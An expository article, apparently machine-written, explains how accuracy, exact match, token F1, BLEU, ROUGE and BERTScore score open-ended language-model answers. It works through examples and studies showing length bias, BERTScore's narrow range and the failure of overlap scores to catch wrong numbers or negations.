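# Combining accuracy with ROUGE and BERTScore to score open-ended answers from language models

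## What do accuracy, ROUGE and BERTScore measure?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks mix multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The usual score for multiple-choice questions is accuracy, the share the model gets right. For open-ended questions, the model writes anything from a phrase to a few paragraphs. Benchmark authors often score these answers with ROUGE or BERTScore, two formulas that measure how closely a text resembles a reference answer, usually written by an expert. They then report the two kinds of score side by side or average them into a composite score.

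Researchers use two kinds of score because a program can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing the model's letter with the key, but it can't mark a paragraph that way. Two doctors who answer the same question will write different paragraphs, and both may be right even though their wording doesn't match a reference answer. Human graders can handle this, but they are slow, and few benchmark authors can pay them to read ten thousand answers from each of twenty models. Researchers therefore settled for measuring how closely an answer resembles the reference, which a program can do in seconds. A formula that measures this is called an overlap score.

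### Accuracy, exact match and token F1

For a benchmark of $N$ items,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of items marked right}}{N}.$$

The difficulty in measuring accuracy is deciding which answers to mark right. Multiple-choice questions have an answer key, and a model that guesses at random among four options gets about 25%. For short written answers, the strictest rule is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it is the same string as a reference answer. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used exact match in *SQuAD* for 107,785 questions about Wikipedia articles, where each answer is a stretch of words from the article. Their version ignores punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and it accepts a match with any one of several reference answers. They noted that answers taken from the article are easier to evaluate than free-form ones.

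Exact match was still too strict for people. When Rajpurkar and colleagues took one person's answer to each question and marked it against other people's answers, humans scored only 77.0%. Most of the misses were about inessential words: one person selected "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". So the team also reported token F1, which gives partial credit. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) It treats the answer and the reference as unordered bags of tokens and counts the tokens they share:

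$$P = \frac{\text{shared tokens}}{\text{tokens in answer}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared tokens}}{\text{tokens in reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision, $P$, falls when the answer contains words that the reference lacks, and recall, $R$, falls when the answer leaves out words that the reference has. F1 is high only when both are high, and it simplifies to twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total number of tokens in the two texts. In the monsoon example, after "the" is removed, the two answers have 2 and 4 tokens and share 2, so F1 is 4/6, or 0.67, while exact match gives 0. If there are several references, the score is the highest F1 among them. Human performance on SQuAD rises to 86.8% when measured by F1, and picking a random phrase from the article scores 4.3%.

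### BLEU and ROUGE

The overlap scores for longer text came from translation and summarisation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, proposed a way to evaluate machine translation automatically by comparing it with human translations. BLEU works with n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive words. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the formula as

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},$$

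where $p_n$ is the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in a reference. A repeated phrase earns credit only as often as the reference contains it. Since every $p_n$ is a precision, a system could do well by translating only the few words it was sure of, and the brevity penalty $BP$ closes that loophole by lowering the score of output that is shorter than the reference.

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 as a software package for evaluating summaries. A summary ought to cover what the reference summary covers, so the original emphasis was on recall, though most papers on language models now report F1. ROUGE-N counts shared n-grams. Write $c_A(g)$ for the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in the answer and $c_R(g)$ for the number of times it occurs in the reference. Then

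$$P_N = \frac{\sum_g \min(c_A(g), c_R(g))}{\sum_g c_A(g)}, \qquad R_N = \frac{\sum_g \min(c_A(g), c_R(g))}{\sum_g c_R(g)},$$

and F1 combines them as before. ROUGE-1, on single words, is therefore nearly the same thing as token F1. The differences lie in the cleaning of the text, such as whether the program drops articles, and in the handling of several references.

ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest sequence of words that answer and reference share in the same order. Other words may stand in between. For an answer of $a$ words and a reference of $r$ words,

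$$P_L = \frac{\text{LCS}}{a}, \qquad R_L = \frac{\text{LCS}}{r}, \qquad F_L = \frac{2\,P_L R_L}{P_L + R_L} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{LCS}}{a + r}.$$

### A worked example

Suppose the question is when a patient should stop taking warfarin, a blood thinner, before an operation, and the reference answer is "Stop warfarin five days before surgery". One model writes "Stop warfarin two days before surgery", which is dangerously wrong because the drug takes days to wear off. Another writes "Withhold the anticoagulant from day minus five", which is right because an anticoagulant is a blood thinner and clinicians count the day of surgery as day zero.

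The wrong answer and the reference both have 6 words. They share "stop warfarin … days before surgery", so their longest common subsequence (LCS) is 5 words. Precision and recall are both 5/6, which gives a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.83. The right answer has 7 words and shares only "five" with the reference, so the LCS is 1, precision is 1/7, recall is 1/6, and F1 is 2/13, or 0.15.

| Score | "Stop warfarin two days before surgery" (wrong) | "Withhold the anticoagulant from day minus five" (right) |
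|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1, articles dropped | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

These figures don't use stemming, an option in most ROUGE software that reduces words to their stems so that "day" matches "days". Stemming doubles the right answer's ROUGE-1 to 0.31. Its ROUGE-L stays at 0.15 because the reference has "five" before "days" and the answer has "day" before "five", so the common subsequence can include only one of the two words.

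BLEU can't rank these two short answers. Neither shares a run of four words with the reference, so $p_4$ is zero and the whole product is zero for both. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets, where the program adds up matches over all sentences before computing the precisions. To score a single sentence, researchers use a smoothed variant.

In a multiple-choice version of the same question, with "two days" and "five days" among the options, the first model would score 0 on accuracy and the second would score 1.

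### BERTScore

Counting shared words can underrate a good answer, because people can say the same thing in different words. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore instead compares numerical representations that stand in for meaning. They come from BERT or a related pretrained language model, which turns each token of a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words as well as on the token itself, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors.

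The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the reference and the answer through the model, which gives a vector for every token in each.
2. Compute the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between every reference token $i$ and every answer token $j$. With vectors scaled to length 1 this is their inner product, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.
3. Match each token to its most similar counterpart in the other text. Zhang and colleagues call this greedy matching, since each token takes its best partner regardless of whether another token has already taken it.
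4. Average the similarities of the matches.

In symbols, for a reference of $r$ tokens and an answer of $a$ tokens,

$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \max_{j}\, s_{ij}, \qquad P_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{a}\sum_{j=1}^{a} \max_{i}\, s_{ij},$$

and F1 follows in the usual way. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence than common ones, though Zhang and colleagues found that it helped only sometimes.

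The raw numbers need care. Cosine similarity can run from −1 to 1, but in practice almost all BERTScores fall in a narrow band near the top. Zhang and colleagues therefore added baseline rescaling. For each language and model they paired random sentences from the web, a million pairs in all, took the average BERTScore of those pairs as a baseline $b$, and stretched the scale so that $b$ becomes zero:

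$$\hat{F}_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{F_{\text{BERT}} - b}{1 - b}.$$

The software's download page, PyPI's *BERTScore*, gives an F1 of 0.959 raw and 0.759 rescaled for one set of English example texts. Solving for $b$ gives about 0.83, which is roughly what two unrelated English sentences score with the default model. A raw score of 0.87 becomes only about 0.23 after rescaling. Rescaling is linear, so it never changes which of two answers scores higher, but it makes a large difference when BERTScore is averaged with another metric.

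A benchmark needs its own version of this baseline. A metric's random floor is its score when each answer is paired with the reference for a different question. This floor is probably higher than $b$ for a specialised benchmark, because two answers about cardiology share more vocabulary than two sentences from random web pages.

BERTScore gives different scores depending on which model and layer supply the vectors, so the package's PyPI page advises users to publish a code that identifies their configuration. The default for English is the 17th layer of RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT. With this model, the software cuts off any text after 510 tokens, so the end of a longer answer has no effect on its score.

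Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems. In both tasks, the system works from a source (a foreign sentence or a picture), and the reference is a human translation or caption of it. Even in these tasks, the choice of BERTScore variant mattered a good deal. For twelve captioning systems, the correlation with human judgement was 0.89 for BERTScore recall, 0.32 for F1 and −0.11 for precision, compared with 0.09 for ROUGE-L. For translation, Zhang and colleagues recommended F1. They did not set out to measure whether answers to medical or legal questions are true.

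### Checking a metric against human ratings

Correlation with human ratings is the standard evidence for or against a metric. Researchers collect answers from several models, have people rate them, and measure how well the metric agrees with the ratings. Item-level correlation compares the metric's scores with the ratings across individual answers. Model-level correlation compares each model's average score with its average rating over all questions, so each model contributes one data point.

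There are several coefficients to choose from, each running from −1 to 1:

- Pearson's $r$ measures how close the points lie to a straight line.
- Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks, so only the order of the scores counts and the distances between them don't.
- Kendall's $\tau$ looks at every pair. Without ties, it is the share of pairs that metric and humans put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

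The choice of correlation coefficient can change how closely a metric appears to agree with human ratings. Suppose three models have human averages of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.80, and metric averages of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.60. The metric reverses the order of the first two models, which are nearly tied, but correctly places the third well ahead. Pearson's $r$ is 0.998, while Spearman's $\rho$ is 0.5 and Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.33. Near-ties are common among real systems, and according to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), this is why the annual comparison of translation metrics switched to Pearson for whole systems in 2014. However, one very good or very bad model can produce a high Pearson correlation almost by itself, as the third model does here.

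When the human label is either right or wrong, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a more natural measure. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Zhang and colleagues used it to test whether metrics could distinguish paraphrases from sentence pairs that only look alike. On ordinary question pairs from Quora, ROUGE-L scored 0.74 and BERTScore F1 scored 0.76. On pairs built by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", ROUGE-L fell to 0.54 and BERTScore to 0.69.

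Published "item-level" figures can be different statistics. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways of working with single answers: pool all answers from all models, compare the models' answers to one question at a time, or compare one model's answers across questions. They use "item level" only for the third, and call the model level "system level". Across 32 metrics and 30 sets of human ratings, different correlation measures ranked the metrics differently.

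Model-level correlations were often unreliable too. Gao and colleagues randomly split the questions into two halves and ranked the metrics on each half. The two rankings agreed with a $\tau$ of 0.77 with Pearson on pooled answers, but only 0.49 with Spearman or Kendall at the model level. Their datasets have between 5 and 16 systems each, and five systems give only ten pairs to compare.

### Why the two levels can disagree

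A metric can be nearly useless for marking a single answer and still rank models correctly, because averaging over many questions reduces noise. Suppose right answers get an overlap score of 0.40 on average and wrong answers 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in each group. The AUROC is then about 0.57, barely better than chance. If model A is right on 80% of questions and model B on 40%, their expected average scores are 0.39 and 0.37. Model A then scores higher only about 7 times in 10 over 50 questions, but about 99 times in 100 over 1,000 questions.

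Averaging does not reduce bias. If A loses 0.03 on every answer because it writes tersely, its expected average falls to 0.36, below B's, and adding questions only makes the wrong order more certain. Even a metric that separates right from wrong answers almost perfectly within each model's output will misrank two models if the better one's style lowers its score by more than the true gap between them. A penalty that falls equally on all models makes their scores too low but doesn't change their ranking.

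Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, describe automatic metrics as biased but much less variable than human ratings, which are unbiased. In machine translation, they found that metrics pick the better of two systems more reliably than human raters do when there are few human ratings or when the two systems are close in quality. The finding about close systems needs checking before it is applied to question answering, because it depends on the metric's bias being similar for both systems.

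In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Chinese-to-English translation, BLEU and BERTScore agreed with human ratings much more closely at the model level than on single sentences. The model-level Pearson correlation was 0.98 for BLEU and 0.99 for BERTScore F1. On single sentences, Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.18 for BLEU and 0.26 for BERTScore F1. The drop is partly due to the change of coefficient, since $\tau$ is usually lower than Pearson's $r$. But a $\tau$ of 0.26 means that BERTScore puts about 63 in 100 pairs of translations in the same order as the human raters, compared with 50 by chance.

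Gao and colleagues found an even wider gap. Averaged over their datasets, ROUGE-L's correlation with human ratings was 0.53 at the model level and −0.03 across one model's answers. For BERTScore F1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.02. Two thirds of those datasets contain ratings of stories or dialogue, where a good answer can look nothing like the reference, so the correlations are probably lower than they would be for questions with a definite answer.

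Language-model judges, which are models prompted to grade other models' answers, show the same divergence in a milder form. When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo for ratings from 0 to 100, its correlations were 0.92 and 0.35. *Judging the Judges* (2024) compares a judge with a consistent bias to a very strict teacher, who marks everyone too low but may still rank the class correctly.

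## Why can a right answer score low and a wrong one high?

Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't remove a metric's bias, so the sources of bias matter even when only each model's average is reported. Most of them stem from the fact that overlap scores weight all words roughly equally, while an answer's correctness often depends on one or two. In the warfarin example, it depended on "five", one of six words.

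### Synonyms, codes and other valid answers

Cancer registrars turn medical records into standard codes. To a registrar, "Bladder NOS" (not otherwise specified) and "C67.9" name the same tumour site, but they share no words, so every version of ROUGE gives 0. The example comes from Seth, Beheshti and colleagues (2026), in *CRISS*, who built a chatbot for registrars and tested 22 model configurations on 208 questions. A wrong code can score higher than the right name because the common ROUGE software splits text at punctuation. "C67.9" becomes "c67" and "9", so the code for the breast, "C50.9", shares the "9" and scores 0.5.

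Seth and colleagues argue that BERTScore captures the match between "Bladder NOS" and "C67.9" because it compares vectors instead of words. They give no scores for such pairs, and the claim may not hold. A language model splits a code into fragments, and the codes for two different organs share some fragments and appear in similar sentences. The vectors for the two codes may well be closer to each other than either is to the vector for an organ's name.

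Extra references help with synonyms, as they did in SQuAD, but they help much less when a question has many right answers. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, use the example "Name three cities in Europe". If the reference is "Paris, Rome and Madrid", the right answer "Vienna, Oslo and Lisbon" gets a ROUGE-1 of only 0.25, because the two share only the word "and". The wrong answer "Paris, Rome and Cairo" gets 0.75. Nobody can write out all the valid answers, since the capitals alone allow thousands of combinations. Comparing word vectors doesn't solve the problem either, because the vector for "Cairo" probably resembles those of other capitals, in Europe or not. Overlap scores use neither the question nor the knowledge of geography needed to mark the answer properly.

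### A changed number or a negation

Wrong answers gain most when they copy the reference and change the part that matters. Suppose an answer repeats a reference of $n$ words but replaces $k$ of them with words that occur nowhere in it. The longest common subsequence then has $n-k$ words, and

$$F_L = \frac{2(n-k)}{n+n} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}.$$

An answer that matches a 20-word reference except for one wrong number still gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.95. Inserting "not" into an exact copy of the reference lowers the score even less, to 40/41 (about 0.98), because all 20 reference words are still there and the answer is only one word longer.

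The penalty is larger with short references but can still be too small. *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow corrections to a document. In one item, a correction changes the date of an election from 23 to 30 September. A model that misses the correction and answers "23 September" gets a ROUGE-L of 0.5, which is above the pass mark of 0.3 that some studies use.

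*Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) reports a similar experiment on longer text. GPT-4o replaced a few words in each sentence of the reference summaries to make every sentence inaccurate. ROUGE-L and BERTScore hardly fell. The small drop in ROUGE-L follows almost directly from the formula above, since the experiment deliberately kept the replacements small. The BERTScore result is more informative, because BERTScore uses vectors in order to compare meaning.

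Numbers are a particular weakness. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, found that "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20% have a BERTScore of 0.97. They also compared three versions of "Revenue increased by …". The pair with 4% and 40% scored 0.976, higher than the pair with 3.56% and 4%, at 0.964. They give two reasons:

- The software splits "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", so the model has no single vector for the quantity. The two extra tokens also need partners in a sentence that has only "4".
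- Greedy matching pairs "4" with "40", whose vector is very similar, and nothing in the calculation depends on how far apart the two quantities are.

Huang and colleagues measured the problem on a larger scale by changing the numbers in 9,227 sentences from company filings, financial news and social media. They tested whether BERTScore ranks the version of a sentence with the smallest change above the version with the largest. It did so in 92% of cases when the changes were random and in 83% when they followed rules, such as shifting a date or adding a decimal. In a harder test, they compared a change in one sentence with a change in another. Accuracy dropped to 67% for random changes and 48% for rule-based ones, compared with 50% for guessing. FinBERT, a model with further training on financial documents, did no better than ordinary BERT.

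The 48% needs some care because Huang and colleagues measure the size of a change by subtraction, so going from 1,000 to 1,100 counts as a bigger change than going from 2 to 20. Most accountants would disagree, and BERTScore's designers never promised that it would track changes this way. The result for single sentences is more useful. When only a number changes, BERTScore does react, but only by a few hundredths of a point. Two models' answers to the same question will also differ in many other words, and those differences can easily affect the score more than a wrong number does.

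*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested what happens when whole conclusions are false. It gave seven models the abstracts of medical studies and asked for the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a paper that pools the results of such studies. The reference was the published conclusion. In one condition the abstracts were genuine, and in another the researchers had negated their factual claims. All seven models accepted the negated claims and wrote false conclusions.

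On a scale from 0 to 5, a panel of three language-model judges gave average scores of 2.55 to 3.16 with the genuine abstracts and 0.98 to 1.19 with the negated ones. BERTScore F1 barely changed, ranging from 0.835 to 0.855 with the genuine abstracts and from 0.840 to 0.845 with the negated ones. For five of the seven models it was slightly higher when the conclusions were false, though these differences are smaller than the standard errors. Ha and colleagues compared the judges' scores with those of people with medical or biological training and found correlations of 0.65 to 0.81, but only on conclusions from the ordinary conditions. The lack of a similar check on the negated conditions matters little, because the judges' scores fell by about two thirds on text that states the opposite of the reference.

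Negation isn't the whole explanation. BERTScore also gave similar scores to conclusions that models wrote using genuine abstracts and conclusions they wrote from memory, although the judges rated those from memory clearly lower. All these scores are close to 0.83, roughly what two unrelated English sentences get with BERTScore's default model. If Ha and colleagues used that model, the scores contained very little information about similarity, even without the effect of negation.

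### Length

Language models tend to explain themselves, and reference answers are often short. Suppose an answer of $c$ words contains a reference of $r$ words whole and in order. The longest common subsequence is then the full reference, so recall is 1, precision is $r/c$, and

$$F_L = \frac{2r}{r+c}.$$

No answer of $c$ words can score higher than this, because the common subsequence can't be longer than the reference. A correct 60-word answer to a 6-word reference can reach at most 12/66, or 0.18, even if it quotes the reference word for word. The 6-word warfarin answer with the wrong number of days scored 0.83.

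Only the ratio of the two lengths matters. If the answer is $m$ times as long as the reference, the ceiling is $2/(1+m)$:

| Answer length ÷ reference length | Highest possible ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 5.7 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.10 |

With a pass mark of 0.3, any answer more than about 5.7 times as long as its reference fails, regardless of its content. If the reference is two words, such as a person's name, any answer of 12 or more words fails.

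Repetition has the same effect. An answer that states the reference twice and adds nothing else scores 0.67, and one that states it three times scores 0.50. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting false statements by models, reports that repeating text alone changed ROUGE scores in its experiments while the facts stayed the same.

One remedy, used by Shi and colleagues, is to make recall the main overlap score and keep precision and F1 as secondary measures. They do this because models usually reply in full sentences where the reference is a short phrase, and F1 penalises the extra words even when the answer is correct. But adding words to an answer never lowers its recall, so recall doesn't penalise hedging. For example, "23 or 30 September" has perfect recall against "30 September".

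Recall also gives wrong answers partial credit. Shi and colleagues compared two ways of storing a document in a model's weights, the older Doc-to-LoRA and their own PLUME. On questions adapted from SQuAD, with a Qwen3 model, recall was 55.0 for Doc-to-LoRA and 80.7 for PLUME on a scale of 0 to 100. A language-model judge gave them 37.3 and 76.8. The gap between the methods was therefore 25.7 points by recall but 39.5 by the judge, probably because many of Doc-to-LoRA's wrong answers, like "23 September", shared some words with the right ones.

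The cancer-registry study shows how length can mislead when a benchmark compares groups of questions. Seth and colleagues note that correct explanations lower ROUGE when the reference doesn't contain them. They sorted their questions into easy (looking up a code), medium and hard (real cases with ambiguous wording or conflicting rules). Averaged over all models, ROUGE-L rose from 0.077 on easy questions to 0.108 on hard ones, and BERTScore F1 rose from 0.507 to 0.579. Judge scores fell instead. The highest score any model got was 4.39 out of 5 on easy questions and 2.94 on hard ones.

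Higher ROUGE-L scores on hard cases don't show that the models were better at them, because the maximum possible score probably rises with difficulty. A 150-word answer can score at most about 0.05 against a 4-word reference, but up to 0.33 against a 30-word one. References for case questions are probably longer than references for code lookups.

Seth and colleagues also point to the models' behaviour. Proprietary models hedged, asked for more information or declined to answer 23.1% of the time, compared with 15.3% for open-weight models that used the same retrieval system. The open-weight models had the higher BERTScore, 0.580 against 0.540. A definite answer contains words that can match the reference. A reply such as "the primary site cannot be determined" has none, even though it may be the better reply when the case is ambiguous.

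### BERTScore's narrow range

Length doesn't put a hard limit on BERTScore as it does on ROUGE-L, because BERTScore compares each word with the most similar word in the other text. Even a word with no true counterpart usually has a quite similar match, so it still adds to the score. This is also why the scores bunch together near the top of the scale.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that the geometry of the vectors is responsible. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) describes this property, called anisotropy. The vectors cluster in some directions instead of spreading evenly, so even randomly chosen words can have a high cosine similarity. The paper measures anisotropy by averaging the similarity of random words from different contexts, and subtracts that average from other similarities before interpreting them. Greedy matching raises the scores further.

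In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a BERTScore remains after subtracting the random floor. They had five open-weight models with 7 to 10 billion parameters write answers of under 50 words to questions from r/AskReddit, a forum where people ask for opinions and experiences. After they removed every question on which any model refused or described itself as an AI, 11,528 remained. The references were people's direct replies to each question, with a median of 14 per question, and each answer's BERTScore was its score against the best-matching reply.

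| Model | Mean words per answer | BERTScore precision, raw (%) | BERTScore F1, raw (%) | BERTScore F1, rescaled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 86.70 | 86.59 | 26.62 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 86.39 | 86.37 | 25.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 85.24 | 85.59 | 21.11 |
| Granite3.1-Dense-8B | 32.4 | 84.83 | 85.34 | 19.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 84.79 | 85.44 | 20.33 |
| Random floor | – | 83.49 | 84.25 | 13.83 |

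Answers to entirely different questions get an F1 of 84.25%. The models' raw F1 of 85.3 to 86.6% is only 1.1 to 2.3 points higher, so it doesn't show close agreement with people. For precision, the margin is 1.3 to 3.2 points.

Rescaling makes the margin easier to see but doesn't bring the floor down to zero. The figures imply a baseline $b$ of about 0.82 for random web sentences with Krishnappa and colleagues' settings. The floor on their benchmark is higher, at 0.84, or 13.8% after rescaling, partly because taking the best of many replies raises the score. A rescaled score of 20% on this benchmark is therefore about 6 points above the floor.

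The table also shows a problem with ranking models by BERTScore precision, which puts them in exact order from shortest to longest answers. Krishnappa and colleagues measured the gaps between models with Cohen's $d$, the average difference between two models' scores on the same question divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The largest gap in precision was $d = 0.63$. If the differences follow a bell curve, the model with the higher average precision scores higher on about 74% of questions.

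They then fitted one straight line through all 57,640 scores to predict precision from the number of words, and repeated the comparison using the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The largest gap fell to 0.09, which corresponds to winning on about 54% of questions. For F1, the largest gap fell from 0.53 to 0.11.

This correction could remove too much. The study has only five models, and they rank in exactly opposite order on length and precision. If the models with shorter answers were actually better, fitting a line to the pooled scores would remove that real difference in quality too. Scores from the study's three language-model judges don't support that possibility. Their scores for how well the answers reflected the replies barely differed between models, with $d$ at most 0.16. Their scores for how directly the answers addressed the question were higher for models with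 longer answers, the reverse of BERTScore's order. However, length may have influenced the judges too, and the study has no human ratings to check them against.

A metric that scores real answers far above random pairings may still not rank models usefully. Krishnappa and colleagues also computed cosine similarity, representing each whole text as a single vector. The five models' real answers scored 28.6 to 29.2%, and random pairings scored 4.7%. This margin is far wider than BERTScore's, but the models were only 0.6 points apart. The metric may miss differences in quality, or the models may be about equally good; we can't tell which from the data.

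All of this concerns questions with no right answer, such as which job is the least stressful. RECOM tests whether a model's answer resembles what people on Reddit said, not whether it is correct. Its two warnings, about the floor and about length, come from how BERTScore works and are easy to check on any benchmark. Krishnappa and colleagues recommend printing the random floor beside every BERTScore, reporting the lengths of answers and references, and adding length-controlled scores when answers are more than twice as long as the references.

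### A test with eight kinds of answer

The studies so far each isolate one or two causes. Yotkova and colleagues built a dataset, CAP-Correctness, that puts most of them into one test. They took exam questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks (OpenBookQA, ARC and MMLU), removed the options and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write answers of eight specified kinds:

1. Exact: the same as the reference.
2. Equivalent: the same meaning in other words.
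3. Alternative-correct: a different answer that is also right.
4. Overinclusive-valid: the reference plus a true addition.
5. Partial: only some of the required information.
6. Overinclusive-invalid: the reference plus a false addition.
7. Invalid: wrong.
8. Contradictory: the opposite of the reference, or a denial of the question's premise.

The first three classes count as equally good, and the rest are ordered from best to worst. A good metric should give higher scores to answers nearer the top. The test set has 7,827 items, spread almost evenly over the eight classes. People relabelled 1,638 items of the full dataset and agreed well with the intended classes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

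Yotkova and colleagues compared their own metric, CAP (Context-Aware Precision), with five existing ones. METEOR is an overlap score that also matches word stems and synonyms, and COMET is a model trained on human ratings of translations. Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs from differently ranked classes in which the better answer gets the higher score.

| Metric | Spearman's $\rho$ with the class order | Pairwise accuracy, all pairs (%) | Equivalent above partial (%) | Alternative-correct above invalid (%) |
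|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.11 | 51.57 | 36.47 | 36.78 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.17 | 55.35 | 23.21 | 35.74 |
| METEOR | 0.15 | 53.71 | 41.31 | 39.86 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.16 | 56.18 | 51.86 | 57.21 |
| COMET | 0.27 | 61.10 | 47.36 | 61.01 |
| CAP | 0.60 | 77.70 | 59.73 | 73.20 |

ROUGE-L and BERTScore are only 5 to 6 percentage points better than a coin toss. ROUGE-L ranks a fully correct but reworded answer above an incomplete one just 23% of the time. METEOR also does poorly, even though it can match synonyms.

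Two features of the test make the overlap scores look worse than they might on ordinary answers. First, Claude was told to write partial answers that reproduced part of the reference and added nothing, and equivalent answers that used different wording, so the partial answers overlap heavily with the reference by design. Second, ties count as failures. When neither a valid alternative nor a wrong answer shares a word with the reference, ROUGE-L gives both 0, which helps explain how it can fall below 50%. BERTScore almost never produces ties, so its 56% overall is a fairer measure of how poorly the scores separate right answers from wrong ones here.

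#### How CAP works

CAP doesn't measure resemblance. A small language model first turns the question and the reference into a statement $g$, and the question and the model's answer into a statement $p$. Then a second model, trained for natural language inference, reads the two statements and estimates the probability that one implies the other (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). CAP does this in both directions. For a step from statement $x$ to statement $y$,

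$$D(x \to y) = P_{\text{entailment}}(x \to y) + \lambda\, P_{\text{neutral}}(x \to y),$$

and the score is a weighted average,

$$\text{CAP} = \alpha\, D(g \to p) + (1-\alpha)\, D(p \to g), \qquad \alpha = 0.85,\; \lambda = 0.30.$$

CAP is 1 when the answer and the reference are equivalent, meaning each implies the other, and 0 when they contradict each other. An answer with a changed number or an added "not" therefore loses nearly all of its score, however many words it copies from the reference.

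The formula also predicts where CAP goes wrong. Assume that the inference model is always certain and right. The reference implies a partial answer, but the partial answer doesn't imply the reference, so CAP is $0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.90$. An answer with a true addition implies the reference, but the reference doesn't imply the answer, so CAP is $0.85 \times 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.41$. A valid alternative neither implies the reference nor follows from it, so it gets 0.30. On the items with human labels, the average CAP scores were 0.78 for partial answers, 0.50 for answers with true additions and 0.32 for valid alternatives. CAP usually ranks an incomplete answer above a complete one with a correct extra remark. It ranks the complete answer first in only 16% of pairs, compared with 27% for ROUGE-L and 32% for BERTScore.

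Yotkova and colleagues chose $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and the inference model using 1,000 validation items from the same dataset, with answers by the same writer, but did not tune the other metrics. That gives CAP an advantage, though probably a small one. Across the settings they list, Spearman's $\rho$ on the validation items ranged from 0.54 to 0.59, about twice COMET's result on the test set. The conversion into statements is a more serious weakness. It works well for short questions, but for questions with several sentences of context, human checkers marked 33% of the statements as wrong and another 10% as changed in meaning.

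The dataset's mix of answers also differs greatly from what models write. Yotkova and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B about 1,000 of the questions and had people classify the replies. Of GPT-4o's 999 labelled answers, only 12 contradicted the reference or added something false to it, while 235 were valid alternatives and 213 were right answers with true additions. Nearly half of its answers fell into these last two classes, which CAP scores too low. On CAP, its valid alternatives averaged 0.32 and its wrong answers 0.26. The team scored these replies only with CAP, so the experiment doesn't show how ROUGE-L or BERTScore would have scored them.

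## How well do overlap scores work on short factual answers?

Overlap scores work best on short factual questions. These questions ask for a name, a date or a place, which people can write in only a few ways, so an answer that shares the reference's words is usually right. Metrics are also easy to check on these questions, because people can mark the answers quickly and mostly agree on the marks.

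### Exact match and what it misses

The traditional scores for short factual answers are exact match and token F1. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) asked how often exact match rejects a good answer. They collected answers that matched none of the references for their SQuAD questions, and had people compare each answer with a reference. In 55% of the pairs, the raters judged that the answer gave at least the same relevant information as the reference and added nothing misleading.

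Bulian and colleagues then tested how well other scores reproduce these judgements when a pass mark turns each score into a yes or no. With the pass mark tuned on training data, token F1 matched the raters' judgements on 83% of pairs and BERTScore on 71%. BEM, a BERT model they trained on such judgements, reached 90%. All three figures would be higher on ordinary answers, because this test leaves out exact matches.

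These misses had little effect on comparisons between the systems of the time. Luke, then the top system on SQuAD, scored 89.8% by exact match, 95.0% by token F1 and 96.8% by human judgement, and the three tested systems ranked in the same order on all three measures. The systems copied their answers from the article, as the people who wrote the references had done, and had about three references per question to match. With only one reference, Luke's token F1 drops to 87.3%.

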